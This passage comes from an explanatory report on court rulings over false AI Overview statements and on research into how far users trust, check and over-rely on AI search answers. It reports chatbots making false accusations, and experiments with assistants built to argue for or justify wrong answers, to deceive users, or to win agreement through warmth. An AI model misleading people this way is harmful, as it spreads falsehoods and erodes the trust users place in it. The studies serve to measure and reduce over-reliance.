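The ruling has other limits. It doesn't clearly settle what happens when nobody has complained about a false overview, because the court considered that a duty to check might start with a complaint, and these publishers had complained. The court also refused to ban one accusation that appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw. Google could invoke freedom of expression in principle, but the court gave it less weight because an algorithm's output doesn't express anyone's conviction. The trade magazine Security Management overstated this when it reported that AI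 statements have no free speech protection.

Google said it would appeal. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not how AI Overviews work in general.

#### A contrary ruling in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II ruled for Google in a trademark case. A perfume company had objected that AI Overviews named cheap imitations of its branded perfumes. The court held that Google had not used the trademarks itself, because it did not steer the content of the overviews or present them as its own advertising. In the court's view, Google only provided the technical means of presenting other people's content. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* calls this the opposite of the Munich view.

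The two courts disagree about how much control Google has over an overview, but they applied different laws to different facts. The test in European trademark law is whether a company used a sign in its own commercial communication, and that test did not apply in Munich. The Berlin overviews also summarised comparisons that appeared on the websites, while the Munich overview contained accusations that appeared on none of them. A court could consistently treat an accurate summary as the websites' content and an invented accusation as Google's.

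Vetrugno argues that German courts are converging on the Munich view and cites related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. He does not discuss the Berlin judgment. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and a ruling there could bring more certainty.

#### Disclaimers in American courts

American law may give more weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after evidence showed that ChatGPT had displayed disclaimers and that a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have believed its false statement.

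A Delaware judge declined to apply that reasoning at an early stage of *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google pointed to its disclaimers, but the judge had no evidence of which warnings users saw. She refused on 24 July to dismiss the case and left the question for later.

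The ruling does not decide whose statement a chatbot's answer is, because Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck also has to prove more than the Munich publishers, who got their injunction without having to prove fault. As a public figure, he must eventually prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

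A Minnesota case is closer to the one in Munich because it concerns AI Overviews. Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels, says overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it and cited sources that contained no such claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in January without deciding who was responsible for the overviews. According to the company's complaint, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the accusations on Google, even though Wolf River's chief executive had told the customer they were false.

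## Whether users' trust matches the reliability of the answer

The Munich court reasoned that users normally have no reason to check an AI Overview, while the Georgia court concluded that a reasonable reader would not have believed what ChatGPT wrote. Both views depend on whether people check or believe these answers, which researchers can test.

Trust is a user's belief that an answer or product is reliable, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer or acting on it. Trust calibration is the degree to which both rise and fall with the answer's actual reliability. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) uses a model from research on automation that distinguishes calibrated trust from overtrust (relying on a system more than its performance warrants) and undertrust (relying on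 it less). *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers vary a system's reliability and see whether people's reliance changes with it.

### Why average trust says nothing about calibration

Suppose a product gives 10,000 answers, and 9,000 are right. Ana accepts 95% of the answers, whether right or wrong. Ben accepts 95% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones. Carla accepts 89.5% of the answers, whether right or wrong.

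| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of all answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8,550 | 950 | 95% | 10% |
| Ben | 8,550 | 400 | 89.5% | 4.5% |
| Carla | 8,055 | 895 | 89.5% | 10% |

Ben and Carla have the same average reliance because they accept the same number of answers, but Carla believes more than twice as many false ones. Being more sceptical of every answer would not fix this. If Carla accepted only 45% of answers, still without telling right from wrong, one in ten of those would be wrong and she would also reject thousands of right ones. Ben does better because his acceptance rate is 55 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Ana and Carla accept right and wrong answers at the same rate.

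Someone who can't tell whether a particular answer is right may still learn which product is right more often, and rely on that product more. An experiment can therefore test whether people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or reliable products from unreliable ones.

### How labels, links and highlighting affect stated trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested whether how an AI answer is displayed changes how much people trust it. In March and April 2024, 4,927 US adults read answers to the same nine queries. Five were policy questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime, and the other four covered inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and climate change. The answers were unedited text from the experimental version of AI Overviews.

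Participants were randomly divided into six groups of about 800. One group saw the plain text with a statement that generative AI had written it. Another saw the same text in the format of a featured snippet, with a statement that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw the AI version with one addition: links, coloured highlighting, a figure for how many users had found such answers helpful, or Google's explanation of the feature.

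Participants used seven-point scales to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated their willingness to share the answer with a friend. The table gives the differences from the plain AI answer.

| Display | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional label and format | +0.04 (could be chance) | +0.14 |
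| Links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Helpfulness figure | +0.02 (could be chance) | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Google's explanation | −0.01 (could be chance) | +0.01 (could be chance) |

These effects are small. Even the largest effect on trust is only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

The paper concludes that people trust AI search less than conventional search, but this is its least secure result. The difference of 0.043 points is statistically significant in the main analysis, which treats each participant's nine ratings as independent. In 500 random reshuffles of the groups, a difference at least this large appeared 27% of the time. The effect on willingness to share passed the same test. So the AI label made people less willing to share the text, but it may not have changed how much they trusted it. The conventional version was also a single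 snippet, so the result provides little evidence about trust in a page of links.

#### Bad links and coloured warnings

Links raised trust even when one of them was bad. For seven of the nine answers, the researchers made a second version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for these versions, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page, but those whose first answer had a bad link didn't trust it any less.

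According to the paper, links increase trust even when they are invalid or invented. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the experiment replaced only one link per answer. Users might have less trust in an answer with only invented links. Given the margin of error, one bad link could also cancel about half of the trust that links add.

The highlighting used two colours. Green meant that Google had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Participants saw both colours on some answers and only orange on others. The paper concludes that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, but no group saw green alone, and the figures suggest that orange caused nearly all of the fall. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If participants saw each version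 about half the time, the effect of showing both colours was

−0.157 + 0.338/2 ≈ +0.01

which is practically nothing. The researchers had put the orange marks on claims for which they found conflicting evidence online, so participants who trusted those answers less may have been reacting sensibly.

The helpfulness figures had almost no effect on trust on average because high and low figures had opposite effects. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the display reported that 5% to 35% of users had found such information helpful than when it reported 65% to 95%. The researchers had picked these percentages at random, so they contained no information about the answer, yet they affected trust more than links did.

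Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, also found that trust depends on more than quality. When people picked the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better, their choices partly reflected how clear and actionable each answer was and what they already knew.

#### Who trusted the answers more

People with a college degree, people who worked in technology and frequent users of generative AI trusted the AI answers more than others did. Republicans trusted them more than Democrats did. Links had a larger effect on Democrats, on people without a degree and on people outside technology. Google's explanation made no difference overall but raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

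The effect of links also varied by topic. Links clearly raised trust in answers about inflation, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police, but not in answers about the other six topics. Li and Aral compared many subgroups and topics, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

#### What the experiment can say about calibration

The experiment varied the links and labels but kept the text the same, so it can't show whether people trusted true answers more than false ones. Some extra trust in answers with links would be justified if they were usually more accurate, but Agnoli and colleagues found no such advantage in their audit of health answers.

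Two of the nine texts happened to contain mistakes. One of them, the answer about fighting inflation, included tax cuts and more government spending, which are measures against deflation. Yet every group gave its lowest trust ratings to the answer about gun control. The mistake apparently did not make the inflation answer stand out, but the topics differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence.

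Stated trust also predicted behaviour poorly. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less on the page, and trust explained only 0.1% of the variation in time spent. Researchers have to record which answers people accept to find out whether they rely on wrong ones.

### Whether people stop following an assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. Participants got about half right.

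Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chat assistant and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the assistant was GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

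After each conversation, some participants got feedback telling them the right answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Participant's view of the final question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
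| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants who received feedback followed the assistant much less if it had always been wrong, but the researchers detected no such adjustment among those who received none. The third experiment is the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback, whereas the first two ran at different times. Because its groups were small, the researchers could have missed a real difference of about ten points, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as the 46 points found with feedback.

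Feedback did not fully solve the problem. In the first experiment, 61% of participants followed an assistant they had just seen give four wrong answers in a row. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

#### Judging the argument but not the assistant

Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The first conversation in each experiment is the clearest test of this, because the assistant had no track record yet. In these conversations, across the four experiments, AI assistants changed the minds of 82% of the people who disagreed with them when the assistant argued for the right answer and 60% when it argued for the wrong one. This 22-point gap is smaller than Ben's 55-point gap.

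The gap also depended on how sure people already were. In a statistical model of all four experiments, it was about 17 points for people who were 90% confident in their original answer and one point for people who were 50% confident. People mostly search for things they don't know, so the lower figure may be closer to ordinary use.

The gap disappeared when the assistant gave a one-line hint with no argument. Without feedback, 25% of participants who disagreed accepted a correct hint and 32% accepted a wrong one. A short AI Overview may therefore give readers less to judge than a conversation does.

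Participants who resisted false arguments did not conclude that the assistant was unreliable. In the second experiment, some participants had an assistant that was wrong four times before the final conversation. They rejected many of its early arguments, but they still followed it in the final conversation as often as everyone else.

#### Trust starts high

In the fourth experiment, either GPT-5 or another participant acted as the adviser, and everyone got feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, participants switched 83% of the time if the adviser was GPT-5 and 50% of the time if it was a human. After four right answers, the rate for GPT-5 was 90%, not clearly higher than in the first conversation. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting AI models and lose that trust when they see errors.

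A good record may still have some added effect. GPT-5 argued for correct answers more often in the first conversations than in the last ones, which inflated the starting figure. A comparison that accounted for this found a rise from 74% to 90%, which could just about be due to chance.

If trust starts high and only feedback lowers it, whether it comes to match the answer's reliability depends heavily on the kind of question. A user who gets the wrong opening hours from an AI search product finds out on reaching the shop, but may never learn that an answer about the cause of a medieval war was wrong. Bad dietary advice could take years to show its effects.

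#### What people said and what they did

Participants' ratings matched the assistants' reliability better than their behaviour did. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most of them followed it in the final conversation. In the second, which gave no feedback, they correctly judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors, but they followed both assistants equally often. Over-reliance could therefore be widespread even though few Americans in a survey say they trust AI summaries a lot.

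Users' confidence is not a reliable safeguard either. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which a deceptive assistant replaced a helpful one without notice. Participants' accuracy fell to about 20% on questions about unwatched parts of a video, but having an AI assistant made almost no difference to their confidence.

Jones and colleagues' set-up probably made over-reliance more likely than it is in daily life. Participants earned nothing for right answers, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The study also tested an extreme case, since no search product argues for the wrong answer every time.

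### Whether the chance to check improves calibration

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 with web search showed them a correct answer to three of the questions and a wrong answer to the other three. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button for Google results or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

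Participants' trust was only weakly calibrated to the chatbot's accuracy. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that a participant agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. For Ben, they would be 28 times as high.

Participants were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Checking was mostly a personal habit, since 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, including those the chatbot got right, while 63 opened none and relied only on the chatbot and their own knowledge.

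People who said they trusted chatbots opened fewer outside sources. They also agreed with the chatbot more often whether it was right or wrong, which helped them on half of the questions and hurt them on the other half. The paper treats this trust as an existing attitude, but participants rated it after answering the questions, which may have influenced their ratings.

Knowing about chatbots seemed to help participants more than trusting or distrusting them. Participants who were more familiar with AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right. Participants who believed a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

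People who checked more AI sources were more accurate, but those who opened more ordinary web pages were not. Most of the questions were written about topics on which websites conflict, so ordinary pages may have been less helpful than usual. The participants may also have been atypical, because most people who started the survey left when asked to install the extension.

#### Whether a friendly tone misleads people

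Yazan and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic. Its tone did not affect how much people checked its answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong one. They conclude that warmth subtly increases over-reliance.

The evidence that warmth especially increases agreement with wrong answers is weak. Warmth also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right answer, though this result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong answers). For all answers combined, the effect could be due to chance. A warm tone may simply make people agree more, which would be harmful only when the chatbot is wrong. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the warm and neutral versions.

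### How close these experiments come to real AI search

None of these experiments observed people using a live AI search product. Li and Aral used real text from Google, but it dated from early 2024 and people read it in a survey. Yazan and colleagues built their own web-searching chatbot, and Jones and colleagues tested chat models. The strongest evidence that people fail to adjust when answers are wrong therefore comes from outside search.

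*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) addresses this question more directly because it compared an AI Overview display with ten ordinary links. People who saw the AI Overview were less likely to answer correctly, but no less confident. Confidence also matched accuracy poorly across topics. Participants answered correctly 89% of the time on melatonin and 33% on traction, a treatment that applies a pulling force to the body, yet they were only slightly more confident about melatonin.

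Researchers could measure calibration for AI Overviews directly by showing people real overviews that experts had marked as right or wrong and recording which ones people accepted. The researchers would also need to include the links below each overview, since a user who rejects an overview usually reads those next.

### When accepting an unchecked answer is reasonable

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, but people can do this without making a mistake in judgement. A user who accepts answers that are right 90% of the time will sometimes believe something false, just as a reader of a good encyclopedia will. Checking every answer would also take up time the user hoped to save.

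Benk and Sokol describe relying on AI as a form of delegating, one of several strategies that people adopt in advance so that they don't have to think through every decision. The sensible question is then whether the policy works well overall. A simple rule is to check an answer when

cost of checking < chance of error × chance that checking finds the error × loss from acting on it

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and a check takes three minutes and finds 70% of errors. If a wrong mowing height would cause the user 20 minutes of extra work, the expected saving from checking is 0.1 × 0.7 × 20, or 1.4 minutes. On average, checking would take more time than it saves, so accepting the answer without checking is reasonable.

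#### High stakes

Now suppose the user asks whether a herbicide is safe for a dog, and a wrong answer could lead to a vet's bill that takes 20 hours of work to pay. The expected saving from checking rises to 84 minutes, so the check is clearly worthwhile. It would stay worthwhile until fewer than about one answer in 280 was wrong, so even a much more reliable product's answer to this question could still be worth checking.

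Some users say they already adjust their trust to the stakes. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in German-speaking countries, about ChatGPT's errors. About 11% described trusting it less for studies, work or important decisions. The questions were open-ended, so others may do the same without mentioning it. But in the experiments with feedback, people could rate an assistant as unreliable and still follow it, so we can't tell from a survey whether users act on this caution.

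#### Uneven error rates

The case for accepting answers without checking is also weaker when errors cluster in certain kinds of question. Suppose a product is right on 98% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones, and four questions in five are easy. It is still right 90% of the time overall. But if the mowing question is a hard one, the chance of error is 42%, and checking would take three minutes and save an average of 5.9. Checking is now worthwhile, even though the stakes are just as low and the product's average accuracy is the same.

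Error rates vary in ways that users may not expect. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) tested nine Chinese systems, including search engines, language models and AI summaries of search results, on yes-or-no questions. All three kinds of system did better when the correct answer was yes. If the same holds elsewhere, a user asking about a weedkiller that kills bees would be more likely to get a wrong answer to "Is it safe for bees?" than to "Does it kill bees?"

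Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of sources was largely unrelated to whether claims were supported, so users can't easily spot weak answers by judging how credible the sources seem. A user who doesn't check claims when the links look respectable would miss many unsupported ones.

#### Questions without a known right answer

Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply trust calibration too widely, because it assumes that someone can say which answers are correct. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which path to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but shelter mattered more.

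An answer about a weedy lawn can fail its reader in the same way. A user might check every sentence about herbicide, find them all accurate, and have good reason to trust the answer. But if they would have been just as happy with a lawn full of clover, they would have done better to ask a different question.

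## Whether users check answers, and what helps them

A record of clicks may not show whether an AI answer misled someone. Suppose three people ask Google about a weedkiller and see an AI Overview that wrongly says the product is safe for bees. The first only wants to know when to spray, which the overview gets right. The second scrolls past the overview and reads the titles of the ordinary results. Only the third believes the claim about bees. None of them opens a link, so a record of clicks would look the same for all three.

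To tell these people apart, researchers would need to know whether each one read the overview and whether what they believed afterwards was true. Click records show neither. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for laboratory studies that also records scrolling, the text under the mouse pointer and the AI summary. The extension might identify the person who scrolled past, but it couldn't show what the other two believed.

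A click doesn't prove that the user is checking the answer either. Someone who opens the garden centre's page may want to buy the weedkiller rather than check whether the page supports the overview.

### How often people open the cited sources

Chapekis and colleagues analysed browsing records and found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing an overview (26% versus 16%), though the researchers counted leaving the browser for five seconds as ending the session.

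The 1% figure is approximate because the researchers compared the next page each person visited with only the first three links in the overview, so they missed clicks on later links. But when a page appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results, they may have counted a click on the ordinary result as a click on the overview.

Google shows overviews more often on some kinds of query than others, which could explain part of the difference in behaviour. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that accounted for each query's length, whether it was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's habits. When an overview appeared, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high, and the odds of ending the session were 1.6 times as high. For questions, the odds of ending the session were only about 1.2 times as high. The difference in clicking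 was smaller for longer queries.

These controls don't account for what the person wanted from the search. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg will probably open fewer pages than someone comparing lawnmowers, whether or not an overview appears. PPC Land reports that Google publicly rejected the findings, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

### Hiding AI Overviews at random

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees the overviews. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, which Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business ran with Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University. In January and February 2026, 1,065 US adults installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. The extension hid AI Overviews from 374 of them, left Google unchanged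 for 396, and redirected searches to AI Mode for the other 295.

When the extension hid an overview, it moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of searches with and without one.

The paper's June 2026 revision, which PPC Land describes in detail, reports these results for searches that triggered an overview:

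| Outcome | Overview hidden | Overview shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding adverts | 0.62 | 0.37 | −39.8% |
| Searches with no such click | 54% | 73% | +34.5% |

On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups behaved alike. That is what should happen if the extension changed nothing else.

#### What random assignment corrected

An earlier draft, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), shows how much a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of overviews. Among people using Google as normal, 72% of searches with an overview ended without a click to an outside website, compared with 50% of searches without one, a gap of 22 percentage points. When the extension hid the overviews, 54% of the searches that would have had one still ended without a click. The overviews therefore caused about 18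 of the 22 points, and the other four came from the kinds of search that trigger them.

The simple comparison gives a 40% drop in clicks per search, close to the 38% from the randomized comparison in the same draft. The overviews may therefore have caused most of the fall in clicks that Chapekis and colleagues found, though their own data couldn't establish this.

People in the experiment clicked much more than those in the browsing panel, partly because the experiment counted all clicks from a results page, while the panel study counted only the next page visited. The experiment's participants were also active desktop Chrome users recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, and may search differently from other people.

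The drop in clicks came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 87% of them appeared. Overviews lower down had no measurable effect. But moving an overview down might not restore the clicks, because Google chose the positions and may place overviews lower on searches where people would click anyway.

#### Satisfaction and understanding

At the end of the experiment, people who had seen overviews gave Google no higher ratings than people who hadn't. Both groups rated their overall satisfaction, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find, each on a five-point scale.

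Agarwal acknowledged in an interview with Seufert (*Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*) that people might have forgotten small gains in convenience by the end of two weeks. But the survey could detect a large change, since the AI Mode group rated its satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the group with ordinary Google, whose average was about 4. Many people in the AI Mode group had already left or found ways around AI Mode, and they probably disliked it more than those who stayed.

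In the experiment, people who clicked through to a website spent about as long there whether or not they had overviews, and were no quicker to leave. This does not support Google's argument that overviews lead to "higher-quality clicks", which would make the lost visits less important. Hiding the overviews seems to have added visits in which people had time to read something, not just accidental or wasted ones.

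The experiment showed that overviews reduce the number of sources people open, but it did not test what participants had learned. Those who opened fewer sources could have ended up better informed, worse informed or neither. A satisfaction survey can't show whether anyone was misled, because someone who believes a false overview may be satisfied with it.

#### How far a link can reach

In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that about 8% of clicks went to links inside the overviews. If that refers to searches with an overview, that is about three clicks per 100 searches (0.37 × 0.08), which is higher than the 1% in the browsing panel but still very low.

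At these rates, if 1,000 people saw a wrong overview, between 10 and 30 would open one of its sources. Even if all of them noticed the error, at least 970 would have to discover it some other way, perhaps from the ordinary results. An aid that appears in the answer can reach everyone who reads it, but one that works only after a click can help few people unless it also makes them click much more.

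### What people read before they click

People can also compare an overview with the results below it without opening any of them. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded where 36 people in Melbourne looked while they completed ten search tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. Each task used a copy of a Google results page with an AI Overview above ten ordinary links.

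Participants looked at each results page for about 46 seconds, including 27 seconds on the overview and 15 on the links. The difference was larger per word, at 170 milliseconds for the overview and 34 for the links, because the overview was much shorter. Even the first link got only about 100 milliseconds per word.

In fifteen seconds, someone could read several titles and extracts, find nothing that contradicted the overview, and appear in click data as having checked nothing. After the tasks, eight of the 33 people who answered written questions mentioned a need to check AI summaries. One trusted the AI more than the links but still used the links to confirm its answers.

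Participants may also have spent time on the links to find details that the overview left out, rather than to check it. The researchers did not plant errors or test what participants believed, so they could not tell whether looking at the links helped anyone reject a false statement. They had also removed the source links from the overviews because the links didn't work with their equipment, which led four participants to complain that the AI did not cite its sources.

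Fifteen participants found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 preferred the AI Overviews and six gave mixed answers. Nearly three quarters of them had a master's or doctoral degree, so they may have been more careful readers than most.

### Full text, passages or an explanation

Some kinds of help work much better than others for people who want to check an answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 US adults 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals and asked them to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% were wrong.

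The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three aids. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation by a language model. The researchers described this explanation to participants as a check by a different AI, but they had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Sometimes the model instead explained why an answer was wrong.

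The paper reports overall accuracy and how many answers people accepted. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, those figures also give the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, because

accuracy = 0.7 × right answers accepted + 0.3 × (1 − wrong answers accepted)

acceptance = 0.7 × right answers accepted + 0.3 × wrong answers accepted

The last two columns of the table are calculated in this way.

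| Aid | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the explanations clearly made people worse at spotting wrong answers. People with the passages and people with the full article both accepted right answers about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but those with the passages took 28% less time. With the explanations, the gap was only 39 points.

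People did not notice that the explanations had made their judgements less reliable. All three groups were about equally confident. The group given explanations trusted the AI that wrote the answers more (5.4 out of 7) than the other two groups did (4.1 and 4.3), even though they trusted the explanations no more than the others trusted the articles or passages.

#### Why overall accuracy can mislead

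These results also show why accuracy alone is a poor way to judge an aid. Suppose only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. People with explanations would have been right 92% of the time, compared with 89% for those with full articles and 84% for those with passages. Accepting nearly everything produces a high score when nearly everything is true. But people with explanations would still have accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those with full articles, and some of those errors could be harmful, such as a wrong answer about a herbicide and a dog.

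People shown passages also rejected 16% of the right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs sometimes left out what they needed. When the answer was a list or summary, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. An AI Overview is usually a summary, so passages might help less with one than with an answer that is a single date or place.

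The experiment did not involve search, and the researchers told participants to check every answer and excluded work in which they seemed not to have used the aid. Most users of AI search don't check answers this way. The experiment was also a harsh test of explanations, because these were written to justify an answer, and a product could ask its model to look for mistakes instead. Still, a user who asks a chatbot to explain why its answer is right is asking for the same kind of help, and participants who had that help missed most of the wrong answers.

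### Links to single claims

A link beside each claim shows the user which of eight pages is supposed to support it. A link that opened the page at the relevant passage would do much of what the three paragraphs did in that experiment. The product could also show the passage in the answer, so that users wouldn't have to click.

Irons and colleagues provide indirect evidence that showing people a source passage could help them reject wrong answers, provided it is the right passage. Their software selected paragraphs from the article that the answer was about, while an AI search product may link to a page that never mentions the claim. Someone who opens that page could notice the claim is missing, but someone who only sees the link may trust the answer more, since Li and Aral found that links raised trust even when one of them was bad.

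### Marking doubtful claims

A product can also mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. The best evidence for this in search comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, a 2023 paper by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues. They randomly assigned people to research and compare products using either a search tool built on a language model or a conventional search engine.

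People who used the AI tool finished faster and used fewer but more complex queries. When the tool's information was reliable, their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using conventional search. When the tool made a mistake, they relied on it too much and did worse.

In a second experiment, the researchers coloured some of the tool's text to warn people that it might be wrong. People who saw the colours spotted wrong information much more often and made more accurate decisions, but most other measures hardly changed. This is better evidence than the fall in trust that Li and Aral measured for their own coloured highlighting, because it shows that people rejected the actual errors.

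The models in the study are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be harder for a system to recognise and mark. How much the colours help depends on which claims they mark. Suppose an answer engine makes 100 claims, ten of them wrong, and marks seven of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones. Nearly half of the marked claims (7 of 16) would be wrong, compared with 3 of the 84 unmarked ones, so users would do well to check the marked claims first. If the system marked 16 claims at random instead, the colours would mostly lead people to doubt correct claims.

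Marking some claims can also give readers false confidence in the unmarked ones. In this example, three wrong claims are unmarked, so they look as safe as the 81 correct ones.

### Warnings

A general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes," appears on good and bad answers alike, so users cannot use it to identify the wrong ones. It could still help if it made people check more, or it could just make them accept fewer answers of both kinds.

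Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which users trusted an AI system less but were more accurate when it used phrases such as "I'm not sure". This is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean that users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If many of the answers in an experiment are wrong, people will also score better by becoming more suspicious of all of them.

More specific warnings may work differently. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of introducing an AI system that assesses photographs of skin lesions. Explainable AI (XAI) systems give users some account of how they reach their outputs. The 418 participants from the UK each rated 15 of the system's predictions. One group first learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the system's prediction.

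Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance. It did not reliably affect how closely their overall trust in the system matched that performance. Calibration also did not improve as people worked through the 15 cases. But the study measured ratings, not reliance, and most searchers don't see an introduction before they type a question.

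Ventura and colleagues point to another approach from earlier research, which reduced over-reliance by making people give their own answer before they saw the AI's. It would suit a doctor reading a scan better than someone who is searching because they have no idea what the answer is.

### Showing disagreement

An answer could state that its sources conflict and give the case for each side, so that even a user who never opens the sources could see both.

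The closest evidence comes from studies of claim checking, not live AI search, in which a language model argued both for and against a claim. According to Irons and colleagues, these earlier studies found that such explanations may reduce over-reliance but do not eliminate it. A reader who knows little about the subject may find a well-written case for a false claim just as convincing as the case against it.

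An answer can also mislead by presenting a settled question as disputed, so researchers would have to test this on both settled and disputed questions. They would also have to record whether people rejected more false claims without rejecting more true ones.

### Google's link changes in 2026

Google changed the links in AI Overviews and AI Mode several times in 2026. In May, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced the changes in the table. The right-hand column lists how each might help someone notice an error, though this was not Google's stated aim.

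| Change | How it might help someone notice an error |
|---|---|
| More links next to the relevant text | Shows which page to open for a particular claim |
| The site's name or page title when the mouse is over a link (desktop only) | Reveals a poor or interested source without a click |
| Previews of forum and social media posts | May show a dissenting view, or a mistaken one |
| Suggestions for further reading | Helps only if some of the pages disagree with the answer |
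| Labels on links from the user's own news subscriptions | Makes a familiar source easier to find, but doesn't show whether it supports the answer |

Budaraju, a Google vice president, mentioned only one test result in the post, that people were "significantly more likely" to click links labelled as their subscriptions, and gave no figure. More clicks could mean that people checked answers more, but they may also have clicked because they like those publications.

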